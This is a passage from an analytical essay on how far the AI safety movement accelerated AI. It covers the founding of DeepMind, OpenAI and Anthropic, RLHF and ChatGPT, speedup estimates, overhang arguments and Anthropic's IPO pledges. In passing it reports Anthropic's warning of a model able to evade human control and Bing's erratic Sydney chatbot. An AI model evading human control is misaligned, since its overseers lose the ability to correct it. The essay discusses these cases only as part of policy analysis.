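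A rough calculation supports this. Even if Bergal's team had put all of its 2025 grants, over $150 million, into building AI, that would have been about 0.02% of the infrastructure investment that Matthews expects for 2026. If progress were proportional to spending, a year of progress would have arrived about two hours sooner. The same sum is a large share of the AI safety budget, so it could plausibly do much more there.

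However, an average can hide the cases that matter most. In 2021, seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic, whose market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Large companies were already spending heavily on AI when they left, so an estimate based on the founders' share of the industry would have predicted a negligible effect. Besides dividing the industry's growth by its headcount, a funder therefore has to consider how likely a program is to produce another such founder.

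Past mistakes are evidence about judgment, so they can also matter for the next grant even when the damage is over. Richard Ngo's critique is mostly about judgment, so showing a smaller effect on the pace of AI doesn't address it. The argument also doesn't cover political backlash or damage to the field's reputation, which could grow as more people pay attention to AI.

Bergal's survey mostly reflects the years 2020 to 2022. If AI has changed so much since then that the harms of that period are now weak evidence about the effects of the next grant, the successes from those years are probably weaker evidence too. A funder could reasonably argue that recruitment still works much as it did while acceleration doesn't, but would have to support that claim.

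When the public already hears a great deal about AI, another advocacy campaign adds little hype, but it may also add little awareness. The argument that a project adds little hype is therefore strongest for projects that supply something the AI industry still lacks, such as people able to evaluate dangerous models.

### Letting cautious people lead

Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the movement, asked in 2022 why people who feared AI were on such good terms with the companies building it. He compared this to a "fossil fuel community" in which oil executives and environmentalists went to the same parties. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt the ones sensitive to criticism, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, he argued, companies such as Facebook and Salesforce, which he thought cared less about safety, would take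 the lead.

Alexander illustrated the choice with invented dates, asking whether you would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. If the delay is only four years, you might prefer the developer most willing to try whatever safety methods exist. But he noted that the real dates might be 2030 and 2060, in which case thirty more years of safety research could matter more than who gets there first.

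Alexander also thought that fighting the AI companies would greatly harm the movement. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and friendly companies might agree to common rules on publishing dangerous results or help to design regulation. A fight might also lead other AI researchers, whom the field needed to recruit, to see the movement as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Alexander thought the case for turning against the companies was "pretty slim". He conceded, though, that OpenAI's founders could not claim to have been avoiding a race, because founding OpenAI had probably started one with DeepMind.

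Anthropic makes a more positive case for being at the frontier. In *Core views on AI safety*, it argues that large models differ in kind from small ones, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only people with access to them can produce convincing evidence of the danger. It acknowledges that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and calls the trade-off difficult. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the company a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

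A cautious company reduces the overall risk by joining the race only if it is safer than its rivals, has a real chance of leading, and doesn't make the race much worse by joining. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company wins and 15% if a cautious one does. If the cautious company joins and has a 40% chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 18%. But if one more strong competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds three percentage points whoever wins, the risk rises to 21%. A company can therefore be safer than all its rivals and still increase the risk by competing with them.

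The bet also relies on powerful AI coming "regardless", so it is open to Conjecture's objection to the "someone else would have done it" defence.

Opponents mostly deny that the cautious company stays cautious. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said publicly that its staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible (Fortune, 2026). In November, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. Its signatories include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Max Tegmark, the chair of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The Center for AI Safety, which runs its own field-building projects, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*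 (2026) that it had also signed.

Some other signatories founded AI companies, and one, Guillaume Verdon, is known for wanting AI to develop faster, so not everyone signed out of concern for safety. In Nolan's article, Anthropic answers that it wants a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety and show that careful development can succeed commercially.

There is decent evidence that a cautious leader can raise the alarm, which was one of the promised benefits. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic warned in June 2026 that a model able to evade human control might be two years away, and urged its rivals and partners to build an international system of AI arms control. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed AI companies' recognition that a slowdown might be necessary. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that when Coxon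 resigned, Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agreed with his warning. A July copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, has 1,134 entries, 533 of them from Anthropic (akrolsmir, 2026). Officials probably find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who build these systems than warnings from outsiders.

It is less clear that a cautious leader will slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will take the other steps to pace development only if the whole industry does. He also reads self-improving AI as the core of its business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company has good reasons not to slow down alone if a less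 careful one would take the lead. But a company that follows this policy adds to the pressure on everyone else until there is an agreement, so the case for it depends on its safety research and on whether its warnings make an agreement more likely.

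## How far worries about AI safety led to the founding of AI companies

The claim that AI safety advocacy sped up AI development rests largely on the histories of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hardly anyone disputes that people worried about AI safety helped to start all three companies, but there is disagreement about how much their help mattered. They contributed ideas, introductions, money and staff, and a founder can replace some of these much more easily than others.

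### DeepMind

Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that before Shane Legg helped found DeepMind in 2010, he took part in the early LessWrong community and gave talks warning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI as broadly capable as a person. DeepMind also found its first investor, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, through the movement. According to Landau-Taylor, Thiel was a donor to the Singularity Institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, the most important donor in the community around LessWrong, also invested early.

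Landau-Taylor concludes that DeepMind relied on the movement for its early funding. DeepMind did take the money, but he doesn't show that it couldn't have raised it elsewhere. The introduction probably mattered more in 2010 than it would today, because few investors then took AGI seriously and the institute's events were a good place to meet one who did. But a team good enough for Google to buy in 2014 might well have found other funding a year or two later than it did.

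Legg had less influence on the company than this history suggests. By the time Ngo joined in 2018, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, held almost all the power, and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Legg had set up a safety team and a secretive team that worked directly on AGI, which some of Ngo's friends called the "danger team". Both struggled to recruit because few people at DeepMind took AGI seriously. For a while the secretive team built a huge virtual world called Gaia, where AI agents would hunt and eat one another in the hope that intelligence would develop as it had in evolution. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it.

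The DeepMind founder who had worried most about AGI seems to have neither restrained the company nor sped it up much. DeepMind may have done more to speed up AI by frightening people outside the company.

### OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought that almost certainly no one could. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed a nonprofit lab that would treat safety as a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed. These emails appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

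This fits Landau-Taylor's picture of a founder who builds AI for fear that someone careless will build it first. It is also good evidence, because Altman wrote it privately and before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out. He may have been telling Musk what Musk wanted to hear, but in that case Musk, at least, must have cared about the danger.

It is harder to say where the founders got the worry. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before OpenAI was founded. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter on AI safety at a 2015 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, and Landau-Taylor treats that conference as the immediate inspiration for OpenAI. He also writes that Yudkowsky's arguments explicitly inspired the founding team. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with doing a lot to accelerate AGI, though he may have been partly teasing,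 since Yudkowsky wants the work stopped.

The published emails from 2015 mention Google and DeepMind but not Bostrom or Yudkowsky. In April 2026, Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and had reasons to present himself as its conscience, but his testimony fits the emails. It also doesn't rule out the influence of writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because Page's indifference would only alarm someone who already thought AI was dangerous. Musk illustrated that danger to the jury with *The Terminator*, which gives some support to the view that films had already spread the idea.

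No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's founders betrayed their original purpose. Musk had given OpenAI at least $38 million, lost a power struggle with Altman and left in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of stealing a charity. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "sour grapes" from a man who now ran a rival AI company. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict, and Fortune (2026) reported that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot. Musk announced an appeal. The Decoder (2026) pointed out that the jury never ruled on the allegations themselves, so the emails matter much more to historians than the verdict does.

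The emails also show how quickly a project meant to make AI safer became a race. In June 2015 Altman advised holding back a letter on AI regulation until the lab had started. In November Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year after hearing that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to all of OpenAI's recruits. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told Brockman to do whatever it took to hire the best people.

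The movement tried to warn OpenAI's founders. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted sent Musk an essay by Scott Alexander that argued against making powerful AI open to everyone. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to AGI, but that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped with recruiting. Musk answered "Yup". The movement can be credited with an early warning here, but the founders agreed with part of it and carried on.

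By July 2017 Sutskever had a list of what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI, and safety now seemed to require being ahead of competitors. According to the list, OpenAI had to have the best results in the field every year, hire many more people, increase its number of GPUs (the chips that train AI models) from 600 to 5,000, and secure an overwhelming hardware advantage.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million that same year, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant was large for OpenAI at the time, nearly as large as Musk's donations. Sutskever estimated that the additional GPUs would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year, so the grant could have covered them and left about $12 million. It hardly mattered financially after Microsoft invested $1 billion two years later. Even in 2017, OpenAI could probably have raised the money elsewhere,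 given its staff and connections. The board seat was harder to replace because it was the movement's main chance to influence the company from above. That chance largely ended when the board tried and failed to remove Altman in 2023.

### How safety researchers scaled GPT-2 and GPT-3

The movement's largest contribution to OpenAI was probably staff. Alec Radford and Sutskever built GPT-1, the company's first large language model, which drew little attention. Dario Amodei then led the company's safety work, and one of his teams had used human ratings to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. This was an early use of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its behaviour. Amodei wanted to try it on something more serious. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao, who recounts the episode in *Empire of AI*, that he wanted a language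 model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values.

GPT-1 was too weak for that, so Amodei's safety researchers joined Radford in training larger models. The result was GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, similarly says in Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* that the team struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to make the models stronger.

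Hao reports that Amodei next argued for scaling as fast as possible while delaying release. He argued that the resulting lead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe before a reckless competitor caught up. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all 10,000 of the advanced chips that Microsoft was about to supply. Researchers at the time considered a model large if it was trained on a few dozen chips. Many colleagues doubted that the plan would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed him, for somewhat different reasons.

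A model that OpenAI had built partly for safety research also helped it raise the money for the next one. In 2019, Microsoft's executives were ready to invest, except for Bill Gates, who wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about science. OpenAI showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which, according to Hao, persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through.

Amodei's plan depended on OpenAI holding its models back. OpenAI delayed the GPT-2 code by about nine months, but in June 2020 it opened GPT-3 to outside developers as a product, and Amodei apparently felt that Altman had misled him. Critics inside the movement add that OpenAI published its methods, so competitors could learn what to try from each paper and demonstration. They have a point, because a lead only helps safety if rivals can't copy the work that created it.

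The safety researchers didn't scale up GPT alone, and they didn't all support doing so. Radford and Sutskever had started the GPT project before Amodei's team joined. Mallaby writes that Amodei, Irving and Christiano favoured aggressive scaling, and that this scaling set off a destabilising race. But Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that, as he understands it, Christiano opposed it internally. Ngo also criticises Christiano for never saying anything critical of OpenAI in public while he worked there, so outsiders took his reputation as support for the whole strategy.

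Irving then took the approach to DeepMind, which he joined in October 2019. Hassabis doubted that a system could learn enough from text without experience of the world. Irving brought a memo from OpenAI arguing that it could, and in 2020 he and a colleague began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback that became important for Google's Gemini models. This is a clear case of a safety researcher passing a capabilities strategy to a competitor. But GPT-3 went on sale eight months after he arrived and led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, so Irving alone may have sped up DeepMind's work on them by less than a year.

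ChatGPT came out of safety work too. Its direct predecessor was WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, argued that looking things up would make models more honest, and several researchers motivated by alignment joined him. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web.

Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ngo disagrees, citing OpenAI's finding that its human raters preferred a model trained with feedback to one more than 100 times larger that was trained on examples. Beth Barnes, another researcher, replied that this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, since the smaller model had been trained to please those raters. Ngo also points to Microsoft's first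 Bing chatbot, which lacked RLHF and behaved erratically. He seems right that RLHF made chatbots much more usable. But it is unclear how long a company with no interest in safety would have taken to develop it, and any company that wanted to sell a chatbot had an obvious reason to try.

### Anthropic

The movement supplied Anthropic's reason for starting, its founders, its first money and many of its early recruits. Four of the seven founders had worked on OpenAI's scaling-laws paper, and Tom Brown was lead author on the GPT-3 paper. Tallinn was an early investor. Landau-Taylor also cites a $500 million investment from Bankman-Fried's FTX.

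The founders described the split as a disagreement about safety. Hao agrees but thinks it was also about power. In her account, Amodei and his sister Daniela believed that Altman let people think they had a say in decisions he had already made, including the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3. Research on scaling laws had persuaded the group to scale at OpenAI, and it also persuaded them to leave and compete with it, and to do so quickly. It implied that training a leading model would keep getting more expensive, so a new company that waited might never catch up.

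Anthropic held back at first. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Ngo gives it credit for waiting. In March 2023 it wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities work because it did not want to speed up AI progress. A month later, TechCrunch reported that the company was telling investors it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best of the day, which would require spending $1 billion over 18 months. That July, Anthropic let Claude read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times what ChatGPT could handle, and in October 2024 it released an early agent that could operate a computer.

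Critics see this as a slide from caution into ordinary competition. Even some of the harshest concede that none of these releases went far beyond what rivals could do, and that Anthropic was less reckless than OpenAI. In *What just happened?*, Ngo makes the more fundamental complaint that Amodei's early racing at OpenAI did much to create the problem he now says he is solving by racing at Anthropic. Ngo also objects that Anthropic's first paper presented the company as tackling alignment directly when, in his reading, it built a capable assistant in order to have something to align.

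The critics also see a pattern across the three companies. Founders who distrust the current leader raise money and recruit staff from people who care about safety, then come to depend on a large technology company for computing power, and eventually lose the trust of their first supporters. This happened with DeepMind and Google, then with OpenAI and Microsoft, and critics say it is happening with Anthropic and Amazon, which has invested $8 billion. The description is fair, but the high cost of training large models is a simpler explanation for the dependence, since founders with no interest in safety would have needed the same partners.

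Anthropic is the company that most clearly exists because of the AI safety movement, but its effect on the pace of AI is less obvious than OpenAI's. Its founders already knew how to scale language models and would presumably have kept doing so at OpenAI. Losing experienced people would have slowed OpenAI, then the leader, for a while, but their departure also gave it a serious competitor, and the effect of that competition has probably outweighed the slowdown by now.

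### The founders' pledges

After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, some of the wealth created by the company may fund safety work. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from selling shares at $83 each and from a simultaneous private sale. That money goes to the company, but the listing also set a market price for the founders' shares.

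*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which are worth about $112 billion in total at the offer price. That is three times the $37.8 billion that Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated earlier from a lower valuation. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

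If only a tenth of the founders' pledges went to AI safety, that would be about $11 billion, enough for more than 70 years of grants at the rate Bergal's team made them in 2025. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* predicts that AI listings will bring tens of billions of dollars to effective altruist causes, including safety research. But the founders haven't promised any share to safety, and Transformer notes that the Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism. The money could also arrive too late, or faster than anyone can spend it well, and Coefficient Giving says it already has too few grantmakers.

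The pledges don't loosen the founders' control of the company either. The seven jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and Lichtenberg explains that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how to vote that share. The pledges also create a conflict of interest for recipients, because a safety group that expects a large gift of Anthropic stock will gain if the company grows quickly and lose if regulators slow it down.

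If an evaluator credits the movement with these billions, then by the same standard the movement is also responsible for whatever Anthropic has added to the AI race.

### Could only OpenAI have done it?

Hao argues that OpenAI's leaders were wrong to call their path inevitable. In her view, huge language models and the race to build them could only have come from OpenAI, with its billionaire backers, unusual ideology and gifted fundraiser. Ngo replies in *What just happened?* that Hao doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough. Computing power gets steadily cheaper, so someone else could eventually have afforded the same experiment.

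"Sooner or later" could mean a few years or more than a decade. OpenAI planned to use 10,000 chips for GPT-3 when a few dozen counted as a lot. If a few dozen means 40, that is 250 times as many. If everyone else had kept their budgets fixed and a dollar had bought twice as much computing every two years, they would have needed about 16 years to reach the same scale. If they had also doubled their budgets every year, they would have needed a little over five. Sutskever predicted in 2017 that hardware for this kind of AI would become ten times faster each year, which would have closed the gap in less than two and a half years. However, he was trying to raise money, and in the same email he expected robotics to be completely solved within three years.

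In these examples, other companies' willingness to spend matters at least as much as the price of chips. Demand from AI companies also encourages chipmakers to invest in better hardware, so some of the cheap computing that Ngo expects would have come later without OpenAI.

Google is the obvious candidate to have done it instead. Its researchers invented the transformer, the network design that GPT models use, and in 2017 Sutskever estimated that one of its research groups had around 100,000 GPUs. So Google didn't need to wait for cheaper computing. But Hao reports that after GPT-3, Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, and the company's leaders didn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. Executives at Meta turned down similar requests from their researchers. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could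 have raised $1 billion without explaining exactly what it would build and what the product would be good for.

This is good evidence that OpenAI moved first by a wide margin, but it doesn't show that nobody else would have followed the same path. Google was already building large language models, such as BERT in 2018 and the much larger Switch-C by early 2021. According to the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model of its type. The next largest was Microsoft's, which had about 17 billion parameters and was itself more than ten times the size of GPT-2. Some of these projects were responses to OpenAI, so they can't all count as independent. Still, Hao's own account describes researchers at Google and Meta who wanted to build larger models and managers who refused. Those managers could have changed their minds, and a company that already owned the chips would only have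 had to decide to use them.

Hao's strongest claim and OpenAI's claim of inevitability therefore both look too strong. It seems most plausible that, without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived one to five years later. Critics of Anthropic's founders have guessed that OpenAI brought such a product forward by at least a few years, which is consistent with that range.

The movement is responsible for only part of that time. Musk and Altman might have started a rival to Google without hearing of Bostrom, since both disliked the idea of one company controlling AI. If OpenAI brought large language models forward by three years and had an even chance of existing without the movement, the movement's expected share through the founding alone is a year and a half. Its influence on staffing would add to this, because OpenAI would probably have scaled more slowly without Amodei's group.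 If DeepMind survived because of Thiel and Tallinn, that would add something as well, since Musk and Altman would have had less to fear from Google without DeepMind.

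## How much the added hype and investment sped up AI

People worried about safety helped start the leading AI companies, but the harm depends on how much sooner advanced AI arrives as a result. A speedup of one week would hardly matter, but a speedup of two years could outweigh most of the benefits counted in a leverage estimate.

Hype speeds up AI when a warning or a product attracts attention, the attention attracts money, and the money pays for chips and researchers. The effect can shrink at every step. The next product might have attracted the same attention a few months later. Investors may only move money from one AI company to another, or put it into applications that don't improve the most advanced models. More money doesn't always speed up research either, because chip factories take years to build and few people know how to train the largest models. Suppose a launch draws in $10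 billion. If half of that would have arrived within the year anyway, and half of the rest goes into applications, only $2.5 billion of new money is left to speed up research on the most advanced models.

### An estimate in weeks

The most detailed public attempt to estimate this speedup is an exchange between Christiano and Habryka in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. Christiano had published a defence of his earlier work on RLHF. Habryka replied that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

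Christiano found the figure unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had such a large impact because people badly underestimated language models, and that something else would soon have corrected this, probably the release of GPT-4. He also suspected an error in how Habryka assigned credit. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the invention of the transformer and the release of GPT-3 had all affected AI investment. If each got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the investment to be explained.

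Habryka then explained his reasoning. He guessed that AI investment in 2023 would total $200–500 billion, and that market conditions and the success of products could change a year's total by about 50%. He attributed half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, to products. ChatGPT had to account for only 8–20% of that half to have changed investment by $10 billion. Christiano later also conceded part of the point about how separate causes add up. When influences are independent, the squares of their sizes add up, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each have moved it by $10 billion.

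Much of the disagreement disappeared once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. Christiano readily accepted that an extra $10 billion on top of $200–500 billion is an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He guessed that the whole decision to release ChatGPT would bring AGI forward by one to four weeks.

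He didn't derive these numbers, but a simple model gives similar ones. If investment doubles every year, 2–5% more money puts the industry about 1.5 to 3.7 weeks ahead of where it would otherwise be. If only half of AI progress depends on investment, AGI arrives roughly one to two weeks sooner.

Habryka guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that the money ChatGPT brought in would do three to five times as much damage per dollar as the average AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building AGI. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's one to two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks, assuming that the effect grows in proportion to the money, which nobody has shown. In the doubling model, the same multiplier gives about two to eight weeks, because each extra dollar speeds up AI slightly less. A chip shortage could shrink the effect much further, and a new competitor that makes everyone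 hurry could enlarge it. Habryka's own total was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

The inputs are rough. Another participant doubted that the big technology companies were investing close to the $100–400 billion Habryka had assumed, and guessed $50 billion combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups brings the total to $150 billion, and $10 billion is nearly 7% of that. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. Neither man was a neutral judge, since Christiano had helped develop RLHF and Habryka had been arguing against it for two years.

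Christiano and Habryka were closer to agreeing about the effect of training large language models, which probably matters more. Christiano thought the best case against safety researchers was their part in that training, not their work on RLHF. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. Christiano's wild guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and so had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

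### Could another method have replaced RLHF?

If companies could have built an equally popular chatbot without RLHF, the researchers who developed it sped up very little. The best evidence comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they made it from GPT-3:

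- About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained the model to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
- The contractors ranked the model's answers, and the team trained a second model to predict their rankings.
- The team used those predictions as a reward and trained the first model to earn more of it.

Raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained in this way, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

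Ngo cites this comparison against Christiano in *What just happened?*. He describes the losing model as one that had already learned from examples, but that seems to be a misreading, because the losing model was plain GPT-3. The result shows that training on human data can improve a model more than a hundredfold increase in size. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from RLHF, because the small model had also learned from examples.

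In a less famous but more relevant result from the same paper, Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against what appears to be their supervised baseline. A 50% win rate would mean that raters saw no difference, so this is a clear improvement, but not a revolutionary one. It fits Christiano's impression, from comparisons of two later OpenAI models, that RLHF had real but modest effects.

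Ngo has since conceded that Barnes's point about pleasing the raters could shrink the hundredfold figure a lot. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this and found that raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as raters who had, which makes the worry somewhat less serious.

Average ratings may also miss what matters most to a company, since a chatbot that usually answers well but occasionally insults a customer is hard to sell. Habryka's main example was Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he called "economically unviable". The pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Christiano answered that Microsoft had just trained it badly, noting that it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Habryka thought this was plausible but offered to bet that more supervised training alone would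 not fix it. Sydney can't settle the question, because it is a single example and outsiders had to guess how it was trained.

Some of ChatGPT's success may have had little to do with its training, since it was also free and easy to use. One participant thought a chatbot built with cruder methods would have excited journalists and investors just as much. But another, who had held similar conversations with an older OpenAI model, found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

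Even if RLHF was necessary, a company with no interest in safety might soon have developed it. Habryka pointed out that none had, and that the only company he could name besides OpenAI was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow also used RLHF, but Irving led that project. Hassabis later said that he had expected RLHF to fail because it "seemed too easy", and that a real chatbot needed it. This is good evidence that the idea was less obvious than it looks now. We can't infer from it how long anyone else would have taken, because safety researchers developed the method first at all three companies.

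One critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF achieved nothing if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way can still be valuable, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That seems right, as long as he discounts the harm and the benefits by the same standard. One argument against those benefits, which Christiano found fairly compelling, is that researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF, because most of the safety methods he hoped to build on it didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size.

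### What the investment boom does to the estimate

Spending on AI has since grown greatly. Ngo's *What just happened?* cites figures that put AI investment at 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Five technology companies now spend more on capital investment than the world invests in oil and gas production. Matthews expects spending of $650–700 billion in 2026, a rate at which $10 billion is spent in less than six days.

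This makes Habryka's $10 billion look trivial, but also suggests that a fixed sum is the wrong measure. If ChatGPT started the boom early, its effect includes part of what companies have spent each year since. Christiano proposed a better measure during the exchange, based on how many dollars of investment came earlier and by how long.

GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT. If it would have impressed investors just as much, ChatGPT brought the whole boom forward by that much. In a year when spending rises by $200 billion, this shift adds almost $60 billion to that year's spending, nearly six times Habryka's figure. If half of AI progress depends on investment, the shift makes advanced AI arrive seven or eight weeks sooner, which is above Christiano's range for the launch and just below Habryka's.

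This calculation only covers the decision to launch ChatGPT before GPT-4, because GPT-4 was also an OpenAI product. If a product like ChatGPT and the resulting boom would have come one to five years later without OpenAI, then under the same assumption OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by six months to two and a half years. The movement is responsible for only part of that. One commenter on *What just happened?* put the upper limit for the whole safety community at two to four years, because other organisations had been scaling up neural networks since 2012.

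Estimates of the speedup in weeks and in years can both be reasonable because they can apply to different decisions. A researcher deciding whether to improve a training method should probably think in days or weeks, while someone judging whether the movement should have helped OpenAI get started has to consider months or years.

The assumption that half of progress depends on investment is a guess, and the share could change. Another commenter thought chipmakers were already producing as much as current technology allows, regardless of investment. If so, recent investment speeds up AI less than early investment did, and hype does less harm today than it did in 2022.

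### The overhang defence

Christiano defended RLHF with the overhang argument, that faster progress now means slower progress later. Without RLHF, he wrote, people would underestimate AI for longer, so progress would be slower at first and then faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. Similarly, he preferred that training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a company can increase a small budget very quickly. He called neglected work on language-model agents "dry tinder" for the same reason.

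Suppose, for illustration, that early work brings the most dangerous stage of AI development forward from 2034 to 2030. Only half as many chips exist then, so progress through that stage takes a year instead of six months. The world loses four years of ordinary preparation and gains six months with nearly dangerous systems. The argument holds only if a month at that stage is worth more than eight ordinary months, which many safety researchers would accept.

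The trade also depends on there being half as many chips, and Ngo's rebuttal on this point is strong. He argues in *What just happened?* that the difficulty of making more hardware was the best remaining support for overhang arguments, but that AI's early successes have attracted so much capital that this support now looks very weak. In the example, if the early boom doubles the number of chips by 2030, the dangerous stage lasts six months in both worlds, and the four years are lost without any benefit.

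Christiano's point about budgets makes this worse. Higher spending early on leaves companies less room for a sudden increase later, but it is hard to use up that room without also adding to the stock of chips.

Ngo has two further objections. First, Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually speed up its own development, which implies that the effects of an early push compound. Second, many safety researchers now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. If they are right, Ngo argues, work meant to reduce the hardware overhang has moved the world directly towards such a singularity.

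A commenter replied that even a software-only singularity would go more slowly on fewer chips, so an early start could still help. This is a fair answer to Ngo's claim that the position is incoherent, but it doesn't address the fact that the early start helped pay for the chips. Another defender thought that a race would have increased hardware production whenever it began, and would have done so faster if it had begun later. That might be true, but nobody in the discussion estimated the size of the effect.

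Some people who had been sympathetic to the overhang arguments have changed their minds. Marks, who defended most of Christiano's choices, called them "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Another commenter had once found them extremely convincing, but now doubted that progress would have been much faster if the language-model boom had started four years later. On current evidence, the overhang argument justifies little or no reduction in an estimate of the harm.

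### Whether warnings attract investors

Most of this evidence is about products. There is much less evidence for Landau-Taylor's charge that the warnings themselves worked as advertising. Altman's emails to Musk show that fear of someone else's AI can lead a founder to build one, but not whether predictions of catastrophe also persuade investors. Nobody appears to have published a survey of founders or investors on that question.

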